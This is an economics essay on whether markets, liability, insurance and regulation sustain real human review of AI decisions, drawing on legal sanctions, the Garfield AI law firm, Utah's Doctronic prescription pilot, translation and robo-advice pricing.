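Since September 2025, Texas has required medical practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates to the state medical board's standard. American auditing standards make the partner in charge responsible for the whole engagement. Staff at the US audit regulator reported in 2024 that firms expected to supervise work done with generative AI as closely as any other work.

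None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A professional body can punish a member for signing a bad document, but it will seldom hear that a member signed without reading if the document was good.

### Whether sanctions have made lawyers check

In the best-known American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and got court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, holding LoDuca responsible even though his review was only nominal.

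Two years later the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that guidance alone wasn't stopping such errors. Under a later ruling, *Munir*, failing to supervise the use of AI properly would probably lead to a referral, according to Slaughter and May, a London law firm.

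Lawyers are still giving courts inaccurate AI output. VinciWorks describes a large international law firm that reported itself to the regulator after misleading a court with inaccurate results from its internal AI system. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case, reasoning that the number of similar cases showed that fines and embarrassment were not effective deterrents.

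The number of cases could be rising even if sanctions have made each lawyer check more carefully, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023. The researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred such cases by the end of 2025, but many involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Nobody has measured how often lawyers check AI filings that turn out to be correct, and that figure is needed to tell whether sanctions work.

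The small penalties may explain part of the problem. A $5,000 fine is about 1% of the value of the license in the example above. Courts have since moved towards referrals and disqualification, which threaten much larger losses. Cox reports in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (2026) that the English regulator issued a warning note on AI to solicitors in August 2026, 14 months after the High Court's ruling.

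Even if sanctions lead to more checking, software may do it instead of people. It can check every citation in a filing against a legal database in seconds. That would catch invented cases, but not real cases that don't support the argument.

### What a lender that pays for its mistakes would do

Liability gives a firm a reason to review decisions even if it employs no licensed professionals and its customers don't care. In Erlei's experiments, markets worked much better when experts were liable for the result. The invented lender would gain from a five-minute review if it owed customers $1,000 for each wrong decision, but it could also choose a shorter one. These figures use the same invented catch rates as before:

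| Review | Cost of review | Expected compensation | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 1.2 seconds | $0.02 | $8.00 | $8.02 |
| 1 minute | $1.00 | $5.60 | $6.60 |
| 5 minutes | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |

A lender that sells a "human reviewed" label earns the most from the 1.2-second review. For a lender that pays for its mistakes, that review is the worst choice, because it costs two cents and prevents no losses. Liability therefore removes the reason to fake a review, but it doesn't necessarily produce a careful one. This lender would choose a one-minute review over a five-minute one, because the extra four minutes cost $4 and prevent only $3.60 of losses.

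Not every customer who suffers a loss will make a claim. The one-minute review pays for itself if at least 42% of those customers do, and the five-minute review if at least 83% do.

The result changes if the lender owes compensation only when it has been careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that test the lender should do the one-minute review, and if it does, it owes nothing for the remaining errors. It then spends $1 instead of an expected $8, so review would pay for itself even if only one in eight wronged customers claimed.

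That gives the lender more reason to have a review than to make it a real one. If a court accepts a log entry as proof of care, the 1.2-second review protects the lender and costs only two cents. A rule that makes the lender pay for every error avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to judge the review.

Liability keeps humans reviewing AI decisions only where their review reduces losses. If an AI system is accurate enough, it makes so few errors that catching them saves less than the cost of even one minute of review per decision.

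Liability also helps preserve human review only where the law recognizes the loss. A lender usually has no duty to lend, so a creditworthy borrower refused by mistake often can't claim anything unless the lender discriminated or broke a specific rule. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a borrower who ends up with a more expensive loan can't claim under it.

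### What insurers charge for

Liability insurance can weaken a firm's reason to review AI decisions. If the invented lender pays the same premium whether or not it reviews, it saves $1 a decision by dropping the one-minute review, and the insurer pays for the extra errors. The insurer could restore the incentive by giving a discount of more than $1 on each reviewed decision, which it can afford because review cuts its expected payments by $2.40. It could also make the lender bear at least $417 of each $1,000 loss.

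An insurer would also make a better certifier than most. If the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, real one-minute reviews would save the insurer $240,000 in claims, so the insurer has a good reason to plant test files and would lose money if it made the test too easy. The lender also risks losing its cover if it lies to its insurer about its reviews, while the same lie on its website may have no consequences.

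So far, insurers' responses to AI have mostly been crude. Verisk, which writes standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The clauses make no exception for output that a person has checked. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for professional and directors' policies. A firm with one of these exclusions bears its own AI losses. This could encourage it to review more, but a small firm might simply go bankrupt after a large claim.

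Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard, AIUC-1, and outside testing. Both companies judge an AI system largely by its performance. If the price depends on measured errors, a firm can lower it either by improving the AI or by hiring reviewers.

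Some insurers ask professionals applying for cover whether a person checks their AI output, and the answer may affect the terms. But no insurer is known to publish a price for human review or a discount for firms that provide it. Such a discount would be useful evidence of what review is worth, because the insurer would have its own money at stake.

### A law firm that charges £7.50 a letter

Garfield, an English law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts, shows how little professional time a licensed service may need. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized it in 2025 as the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. Under the SRA's fairly strict terms, the system can't propose case law, must get the client's approval before each step, and operates under named solicitors who are responsible for everything it produces. Like every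 regulated law firm, Garfield must also carry insurance.

According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim. If a solicitor's time cost £90 an hour, five minutes of review would cost £7.50, and the £2 fee would cover only 80 seconds. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder and an experienced litigator, planned to read every document at launch and later to check only a sample chosen by risk. Documents outside the sample would then go out with the client's approval but no professional review.

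*A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) reported in July that Garfield's clients still don't deal with a human lawyer, while Young reviews AI content and handles difficult cases. By then Garfield had won a trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) reports that Garfield prepared every document for the three-hour hearing without a human lawyer, and a barrister argued the case in court. The other side had a solicitor and a barrister. One win in a small claim is weak evidence of quality, but it shows that a court will hear a case prepared this way.

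Young also told Legal Futures that other law firms could use Garfield to attract clients who "would prefer a human overseen solution", and that people would want human lawyers for larger claims. Conclusive Legal, a newer firm that the SRA has also approved, seems to agree that human involvement attracts clients, as it describes itself as AI-powered but "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). Lawfairy goes further than Garfield and calls itself technology-only. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that Lawfairy completed its first consumer case, a British visa for a Swiss client, in November.

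Licensed firms also compete with businesses that need no license. In England and Wales, the law reserves only certain legal work, such as conducting a court case, for authorized people. On December 4, 2026, the government praised four companies for using AI to improve access to justice. Rose notes in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (2026) that three of them are unregulated. If a license adds the cost of supervision but customers don't value it, companies have a reason to stick to work that doesn't require one.

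### A prescriber in name

Utah has gone further by suspending part of its licensing law. Doctronic, an American health company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Its terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Review declines in three phases:

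| Phase | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Only the first phase counts as human review, because in later phases a patient could be taking the pills before a doctor looks at the case. The AI still has to pass doubtful cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for one. News reports describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026), for example, says doctors must review 250 renewals in each class of drug.

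Drug Topics (2026) reports that, under the agreement, a doctor can be the "named prescriber" of a renewal without doing anything else for it, although the pharmacist must be able to see that it came from an automated system. Utah agreed not to take licensing action against a doctor merely for being named, but patients can still sue. The state has therefore removed the risk to the doctor's license, which normally gives a signature its value, leaving liability as the safeguard. Doctronic can't mention the agreement in its advertising without permission, so it can't freely use the state's approval as a certification mark.

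Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. According to IT Brief UK, the company says this gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Insurance can cover a claim without establishing who is legally liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said courts hadn't worked out whether a company like Doctronic is responsible in the way a signing doctor is, mostly because nobody had asked them to rule on it.

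In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, objecting that every refill needs a clinical decision by a licensed practitioner and that the state hadn't consulted the board first. Leland's model gives a reason to treat the objection with some caution, since doctors earn money from refills, but it may still be right. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were approving every renewal before it went out, and KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state refused to end the pilot.

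That reply was true only of the first phase, which has lasted longer than its 250 patients might suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that doctors were still reviewing every case seven months into the partnership. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information but a second doctor thought it unnecessary. For every 100 requests, the first doctor would therefore question six or seven of the AI's 72 recommended renewals, and about two would still be in doubt after a second opinion.

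These results come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review. The results suggest that much of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation likewise says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that holds up, reading every renewal will look increasingly hard to justify at $4 each, the price Medical Economics reports.

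Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. On October 9, Doctronic was still one of four AI companies in the state's pilots, which two health systems had also joined (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Nolla Health, another of the four, can go beyond renewals and have its AI write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month and with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The federal drug regulator has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

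### Who answers for the machine

Defenders of the professional signature say it keeps a competent person in charge, because someone who could lose a licence will slow down, ask questions and sometimes refuse, whatever the employer wants. Critics reply that the signature mainly gives everybody someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

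In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber for failing to guard against a bored driver's inattention.

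The right view depends mostly on whether the person who signs controls the workload. Young owns part of Garfield and decides how many documents to check, so it is fair to hold him responsible if he checks too few. An employed doctor with a speed target is in a much weaker position, because the employer may object if the doctor slows down and a patient may sue if the doctor doesn't. A rule punishing employers who set an impossible pace would protect review better than another warning to doctors.

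Utah's named prescriber fits neither view well. The doctor risks no licensing action for letting their name be used on the AI's prescription renewals, and isn't in charge of those decisions. Patients who see the name could easily assume that a doctor made the decision, although Doctronic has to tell them at the start that they are dealing with AI.

Another possibility is to license the AI itself. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah has in effect already done this. The state's presentation lists a form of AI licensing among several long-term options. It would include a federally evaluated training stage, a "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Other states are instead passing laws to keep licenses attached to humans, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

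The threat of licence suspension would have to deter the company that sells an AI system, since the software has no livelihood to lose. It could be quite effective, because suspending one system's licence would stop all of the company's income from that system at once, while a hospital loses only one employee when a doctor is suspended. But a regulator might hesitate to suspend a system that thousands of patients rely on for their medicine. And a company that kept its licence by making the AI more accurate would not need a human reviewer.

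## How price competition limits the market for human review

Price competition confines human review to a minority of customers because any lender can charge less for the same decision by leaving out the reviewer. As AI systems become more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, so customers have less reason to pay for them.

### How a market splits into two tiers

Economists speak of vertical differentiation when everybody agrees that one version of a product is better but people differ in how much they would pay for the improvement. Suppose a reviewed decision sells for *P* and an unreviewed one for *p*. In the standard model, a customer who values review at *v* buys it if

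*v* ≥ *P* − *p*

Whether customers buy review depends only on the gap between the reviewed and unreviewed prices. For the hypothetical lender, that gap can't stay below $5, the cost of a review. One customer in five values review at $8 and will buy it. The others would pay only $1, so the lender would lose $4 on each review it sold them. An honest reviewed tier can therefore make money for years while 80% of decisions go unreviewed.

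Real customers differ more gradually. Suppose the amounts they would pay for review are spread evenly from $0 to $8. If honest lenders compete until the price gap is $5, three in eight customers buy review. A lender that is the only one offering review earns the most with a gap of $6.50, at which fewer than 19% buy it. If the gap must also be large enough for honesty to be more profitable than cheating, it has to be $7.63 when the chance of exposure is 10% a year, and fewer than 5% buy review.

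Lenders also have a reason to offer different tiers. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 that two competing firms do better by choosing different levels of quality, because firms with identical products undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A lender whose rival already sells reviewed decisions may therefore prefer to sell cheaper, unreviewed ones, even if it could review just as well.

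Shaked and Sutton found that if better quality adds little to the cost of each sale, the best firm can cut its price far enough to win even the customers at the bottom of the market. A more accurate AI model fits this case, since a developer trains it once and can then use it for every applicant. Human review costs another $5 for each applicant, so only customers who will pay that much buy it.

### When unreviewed decisions get better

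The hypothetical lender's AI now gets 0.8% of decisions wrong. The next table shows how much human review is worth to the customers who value it most as that rate falls and the error rate after review stays at 0.2%.

| Errors without review | Loss that review avoids | Value of human involvement itself | Total value | Gain or loss after the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $6 | $2 | $8 | $3 |
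| 0.5% | $3 | $2 | $5 | $0 |
| 0.3% | $1 | $2 | $3 | −$2 |
| 0.2% | $0 | $2 | $2 | −$3 |

At 0.3%, the reviewed tier disappears unless customers value human involvement itself at more than $4, twice the assumed $2. Paid experiments with creative work suggest that even $2 is too high. Sellers may also be slow to notice how little human involvement is worth to customers. In the market that Conlon and Schwardmann built, amateur designers at first expected AI games to fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less, but the AI games fetched more. A lender's managers could similarly overestimate what their reviewers add.

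In the table, the reviewer is assumed to catch three-quarters of the errors in the first row but only a third when the AI's error rate is 0.3%. That is plausible if AI developers fix the easy mistakes first and leave those that people also miss. A reviewer who still caught three-quarters would cut the error rate from 0.3% to 0.075%, which is worth $2.25. Adding the $2 for human involvement would bring the value of review to $4.25, which is still less than it costs.

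As AI improves, human review should last longest on large decisions such as mortgages and business loans. Reducing the error rate by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 to the lender's ordinary customers, but $50 to someone who would lose $50,000 from a wrong decision. If customers don't value human involvement for its own sake, a $5 review that achieves this reduction pays for itself only where a mistake costs more than $5,000.

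Review could also get cheaper. If software gathered the documents and marked the doubtful points, a reviewer might find the same errors in one minute, at a cost of $1. Review worth $3 would then be profitable again. But reviewers might stop looking anywhere the software hasn't marked, and so miss the errors it overlooked, which are the ones they are there to find.

### Falling AI prices and steady wages

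*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

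*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the fall in price, 5- to 10-fold a year, and finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive. A lender that needs only a fixed level of accuracy doesn't have to buy the most advanced model. The benchmarks in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) cover math, science and games of skill, so prices for loan decisions may move differently. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that finished work includes retries, checks and a person's sign-off, and expected its price to fall much more slowly.

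Cheaper AI does little to directly reduce demand for reviewed decisions. If the price of the invented lender's 10-cent decision fell 13-fold, it would cost less than a cent. A reviewed decision would then cost about 650 times as much as an unreviewed one, up from 51 times, but the difference would still be $5. Customers would still be deciding whether review is worth $5 to them.

Cheap AI is a bigger threat when the lender uses it to check decisions. Suppose a second AI system, for another 10 cents, catches half of the errors, leaving an error rate of 0.4%. A person who catches three-quarters of the remaining errors lowers the rate to 0.1%, which saves the customer $3 instead of $6. Including the $2 for human involvement, review would be worth exactly the $5 it costs, so the lender would earn no margin on it and would lose that financial reason to be honest.

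Reviewers' wages are unlikely to fall. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did a century earlier, yet musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has grown. The same applies to a reviewer who spends five minutes reading a file. If wages rise by 3% a year, a $5 review will cost $6.72 after ten years. Mass unemployment caused by AI could lower wages, but it would also leave customers with less to spend.

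### Whether richer customers would pay more

Defenders of human work reply that AI will make people richer, and that richer people spend more on services performed by people. This may not help human review much, because reviewers' wages may rise along with their customers' incomes.

Suppose the AI's error rate has fallen to 0.3%, so review avoids $1 of loss, and suppose that everybody's income, including the reviewer's, is multiplied by *g*. Review then costs 5*g* dollars. If the value that customers put on human involvement grows in proportion to their income, it becomes 2*g*, and the tier survives only if

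1 + 2*g* ≥ 5*g*

That condition never holds when incomes are rising. Human involvement has to be a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If its value grew with the square of income, the condition would become 1 + 2*g*² ≥ 5*g*, which holds once incomes have risen about 2.3-fold. That takes 42 years if incomes grow 2% a year, or less than nine years if they grow 10%.

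The tier could return sooner if customers' incomes rose and reviewers' wages didn't, perhaps because the gains from AI went mostly to shareholders while people who had lost other jobs competed to review files. If customers' incomes doubled and wages stayed flat, human involvement would be worth $4 to them instead of $2, and review would just cover its cost. But if customers put no value on human involvement itself, higher incomes wouldn't make them willing to pay for it.

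### Three prices for a translation

The translation market has already split into price tiers, much as the model predicts. Raw machine output is the cheapest, and human translation from scratch is the most expensive. Between them is post-editing, a form of human review in which a person corrects the machine's translation. The international standard ISO 18587 sets requirements for full post-editing, which is meant to produce a text comparable to a human translation.

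The human rates in the table come from *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), which collected rates from freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. They are what translation agencies paid for the four most common language pairs, so the agencies' clients paid more. The machine price is Google's usual charge of $20 per million characters, assuming six characters a word.

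| Service | Price per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | About $0.12 |
| Post-editing | €50–60 |
| Human translation | €90–100 |
| Checking of a human translation by a second translator | €30 extra |

Having a person correct a machine translation costs around 500 times as much as the raw output, yet clients still buy it. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, cites a Chinese industry report that Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, presented in June. Technology alone handles nearly 30% of translation companies' tasks, and about 40% go through machine translation and post-editing. That suggests people check or write about 70% of the work, far more than the one decision in five that the hypothetical lender's customers would have a person review.

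One reason may be that machine translation has made mistakes more often than the lender's AI does. Translation is also easier to judge than a loan decision. A client's foreign customers will notice a ridiculous sentence and tell the client about it, so the client can see the benefit of paying for a human translator. Peng says no reputable publisher prints raw machine output, although Peng trains translators and so has an interest in stressing this.

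But the figures cover paid work by translation companies, and most unreviewed translation happens elsewhere. Google said in 2016 that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day. 樊 counts 6.87 million people in China's translation trade. If each of them translated 2,500 words a day, they would produce about 17 billion words a day in total.

The price of human work has also fallen. In *How AI has de-skilled translation*, published on the *Financial Times*' Chinese site, FT中文网, a Czech subtitle translator says one big agency cut its pay from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing. A translator would have to get through more than three times as many minutes to earn the same. *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that rates have dropped from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters to 150–200. This comparison exaggerates the fall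 because the earlier figure was a 2017 rate for high-end work. China's translators also lost business because of the pandemic and foreign companies' withdrawal.

The 2024 European Language Industry Survey was the first in its series to record an overall fall in both work and prices for freelancers. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), fewer than half of freelance translators thought their work offered a viable long-term career.

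Lower rates can turn post-editing into nominal review. At 9 cents a word, a translator who gets through 500 words an hour earns €45. At the typical post-editing rate of 5 cents, earning that much takes 900 words an hour, and the quickest way to do that is to accept whatever the machine wrote. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, 59 of 81 respondents thought an hourly rate was the best way to charge for post-editing, but only 9 of the 79 agency arrangements they described used one. Only 21% of those who did post-editing for agencies were satisfied with their earnings from it. About half of the translators surveyed by GTS Translation, a translation agency, charge full price for post-editing because they say it can take as long as translating.

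The top of the market has held up better, as the model would predict for work where mistakes are expensive. In the article on 虎嗅网, Anna, the founder of a Chinese medical translation company, says that a full day of high-end interpreting now earns up to 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Her company's annual income has recovered to 600,000–700,000 yuan, nearly what it was before the pandemic. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites interviews with experts from the high-end sector, who used far less machine translation than the researchers had expected.

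Specialist skill supports high prices more reliably than human involvement does. Literary translation depends heavily on a person's voice, but Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated* reports that it paid an average of only 13 cents a word in a 2022 Authors Guild survey. The largest group of respondents earned 10 cents or less, though a few earned more than 40 cents.

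The shrinking middle of the translation market could eventually cause a shortage of specialists at the high end. Clients of Chinese agencies now ask for translators with years of experience, but the cheap jobs that used to give beginners that experience have become scarce or pay almost nothing. Today's specialists learned by translating. If nobody replaces them, post-editing will get more expensive or post-editors will be less able to spot mistakes.

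### Investment advice with and without an adviser

Investment firms sell automated portfolio management and charge more for access to a human adviser. These were approximate annual fees in 2025, not counting the cost of the funds themselves:

| Firm | Automated service | With human advisers | Extra cost per year on $100,000 | Minimum balance for human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.15% | 0.30% | $150 | $50,000 |
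| Betterment | 0.25% | 0.65% | $400 | $100,000 |

Customers actually pay these premiums, so the premiums are better evidence than most surveys. They also fit the two-tier model, because the minimum balances restrict human advice to people with more at stake. A few years earlier, Betterment had charged the same 0.25% for its automated service but only 0.40% for the service with advisers, so the premium for human advice rose from 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points.

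Customers pay for access to an adviser. If an adviser costs the firm $100 an hour, the $150 a year from a Vanguard customer with $100,000 covers an hour and a half of the adviser's time. That is enough for a conversation about retirement but not for checking every trade the software makes. The firm can also count on some customers never calling, a saving that a lender reviewing every file would not have.

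In 2021 Vanguard's service with human advisers managed more than $200 billion, several times as much as Betterment and Wealthfront combined. Vanguard could sell it to the millions of people who already owned its funds, so the difference doesn't measure a preference for advisers. But it shows that a hybrid service can be large and that the cheapest service doesn't always attract the most money. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan both gave up automated investing services in 2024. A 0.25% fee on a $10,000 account brings in $25 a year, which can easily be less than it costs to attract the customer.

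A Vanguard survey cited by Yang and colleagues suggests that AI-based services made up 23% of the advice market in 2022. They also cite a market-research forecast that such services will grow by about 30% a year. At that pace they would outgrow the whole 2022 market within six years, so the forecast may be too high. Most automated advisers at the time followed fairly simple rules for dividing money between funds. Software that can discuss a divorce or an inheritance competes much more directly with the conversation that customers of the human tier pay for.

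### Business buyers

A company that buys thousands of decisions can check how well they were reviewed. Suppose a retailer buys 100,000 credit decisions a year from the invented lender for customers who pay in installments. It could insist on logs of how long each reviewer spent on each file, and plant 200 test files. If the test took $1,000 of reviewers' time and $20,000 of preparation, it would add only 21 cents to the cost of each decision, but a single borrower could not afford to run it.

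Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers for critical functions. A bank could use those rights to examine a supplier's human review process, though the law's purpose is to keep financial systems running.

But being able to verify human review doesn't give a business a reason to buy it. If a wrongly refused customer costs the retailer $60 in lost profit, cutting errors by 0.6 percentage points saves it 36 cents per decision, far less than $5. The customer bears most of the harm. A purchasing department is also unlikely to pay $2 for the comfort of human involvement. With good records, a business could see exactly when review had stopped paying for itself, so it might drop review sooner than a consumer who never sees an error rate.

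Evidence from translation suggests that business buyers want both human work and speed. 樊 reports that 60% of organizations buying language services wanted written translation and 52.4% wanted AI translation. EUbusiness' *Why Europe's AI translation boom still needs a human in the loop* describes an industry report in which many managers who buy translation complained that their suppliers were adopting AI too slowly. The article promotes a translation company that combines AI with human checking, so exaggerating buyers' impatience with human work would have no obvious benefit. It recommends using people for content that carries legal, financial or reputational risk and AI for the bulk of the work. The lender's figures lead to the same division by stakes.

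### AI agents as customers

Personal AI agents such as OpenAI's Dots can already browse the web and make purchases for their users. An agent choosing a loan could treat a "human reviewed" label quite differently than a person would.

The invented lender's less interested customers would pay only $1 for review because they underestimate the risk of a wrong decision. An agent could look up the error rates, calculate that review saves $6 on average, and buy it for $5. If every customer used such an agent and could trust the label, the reviewed tier would grow from 20% of the market to all of it. But the agent would stop buying review once the AI's error rate fell below 0.7%, because review would then save less than $5. People who value human involvement at $2 would keep buying it until the error rate fell below 0.5%. An agent could include that $2 in its calculation if its user told it to.

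AI agents don't always choose by careful calculation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 experiment by Amine Allouah and colleagues, had AI models choose products in a mock online shop. The models tended to favor products with an endorsement badge and avoid those marked as sponsored. Their choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page, and sellers could gain a lot of sales by slightly rewording a description. Those models are now old, but if newer agents still respond to badges, a false "human reviewed" label could mislead them as easily as it does people.

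Microsoft used Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from the same year, to test whether businesses could attract AI customers with fake credentials. The credentials deceived some smaller models, but one of the strongest resisted. More capable agents may therefore be harder to fool, but they may also be less willing to buy. In Erlei's simulations, AI buyers avoided even honest experts unless liability protected the buyers.

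Agents could eventually make lenders easier to check by pooling what they learn from many borrowers. A company whose agents had handled 10,000 decisions by the same lender would expect about 80 errors without human review and 20 with it. Even if only one error in ten came to light, the company would find about eight errors without review and two with it. But it would have to track what happened to users after they were refused a loan, and many might not want an AI company to keep that record.

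## Benefits of human review that buyers do not pay for

A customer deciding whether to buy human review counts only what it does for them. Spillover benefits are the benefits of review to everyone else. Because buyers have little reason to pay for them, the market can supply too little review even when every customer is well informed and every seller is honest.

### Who else gains

The most obvious beneficiary of human review is the person the decision is about. When an employer uses AI to screen job applications, a reviewer who reverses a mistaken rejection helps the applicant as well as the employer.

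Other firms can gain too. Suppose 40 lenders use the same AI model, and one lender's reviewers notice that it misreads the income of self-employed people. Once this becomes known, the other 39 can fix the fault without paying for reviewers of their own. A firm whose rivals still employ reviewers is also under less pressure to dismiss its own, which slows the delegation race.

The public benefits from having people who can still judge AI decisions and correct them, but no single buyer would pay to maintain that skill. Reviewers keep it by using it, and some later take it to jobs at a regulator, a court or a competitor.

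These benefits are hard to price, and some are smaller than they look. If a reviewer reverses an applicant's rejection for a single vacancy, that applicant may take the job from someone else, so applicants as a group gain less than that person does. Correcting a wrong loan refusal, by contrast, usually takes nothing from other borrowers.

### When the person judged is not the customer

Customer demand can't protect people who don't choose the seller. Job applicants don't choose the screening software an employer buys, and tenants don't choose how a landlord checks references. Many American workers get health insurance through an employer, so a patient who dislikes how the insurer handles claims may have to change jobs to switch insurers.

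The buyer may even profit from the mistakes. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Wrongly refusing a claim then saves the employer money, at least until workers start complaining or leaving.

Borrowers are better placed because they choose where to apply, but someone whom several lenders have refused will take whatever is available. In principle, job applicants can also avoid an employer, but only those with several good offers can put much pressure on it.

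### A review worth $6 that nobody buys

Suppose an employer is considering a five-minute human review of each application that its AI system rejects. These figures are invented:

| Item | Amount per review |
|---|---|
| Employer's gain from finding good candidates it would have missed | $3 |
| Gain to applicants and everybody else | $3 |
| Total benefit | $6 |
| Cost | $5 |

Each review is worth $1 more than it costs, but the employer would lose $2 by paying for it, so it doesn't. If *b* is the buyer's benefit, *s* the spillover benefit and *c* the cost, the market fails to supply a worthwhile review whenever

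*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*

The people who gain could in principle pay the missing $2. If the whole $3 benefit went to the applicant, the employer could offer a review for a $2 fee. But that would make people who are out of work pay to correct the employer's mistakes, and would give the employer a reason to keep making them. If the $3 were instead spread over three million people, each would gain a ten-thousandth of a cent, and collecting the money would cost far more than $2.

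*An Impure Theory of Public Expenditure* (Chan and Dinelli, 2017) analyzes a scheme that divides such costs according to how much each person benefits. Here the employer would pay $2.50 and everyone else together would pay $2.50, so each side would come out 50 cents ahead. To set the shares, a government would need to know how much review is worth to each person, and people who expect to be charged have a reason to understate that value.

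### What ethical customers would fund

Some customers might pay for review partly because it helps other people. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models how much such customers would fund. Firms in the model compete to sell the same product and can bundle it with a public good, which benefits everyone who values it whether or not they paid. Only some customers care about the public good. The market splits into firms that sell the plain product and firms that add some of the public good, and both charge exactly what their version costs them.

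Each caring customer weighs the cost of a little more of the public good against their own benefit, ignoring what the other caring customers would gain. Let *G* be the total amount, *f*(*G*) its value to each caring customer and *a* the cost of one more unit. Firms then supply the public good until

*f*′(*G*) = *a*

For *n* caring customers together, the best amount is larger and satisfies *n* × *f*′(*G*) = *a*.

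Suppose 100 customers care about keeping people able to judge AI decisions. A five-minute review costs $5, or $60 an hour. If reviewers already work *G* hours in total, suppose another hour is worth $600/*G* to each of these customers. They stop buying at 10 hours in total, when another hour is worth its $60 price to each customer. But that hour would be worth $6,000 to all 100 combined. The best total is 1,000 hours, when the combined value of another hour falls to $60.

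If the number of caring customers doubled to 200, the market would still stop at 10 hours, because each customer would fund half as much. Real people are probably less calculating. Many enjoy contributing, which economists call a warm glow, so the total would rise with the number of caring customers. Besley and Ghatak find that it would still be too low.

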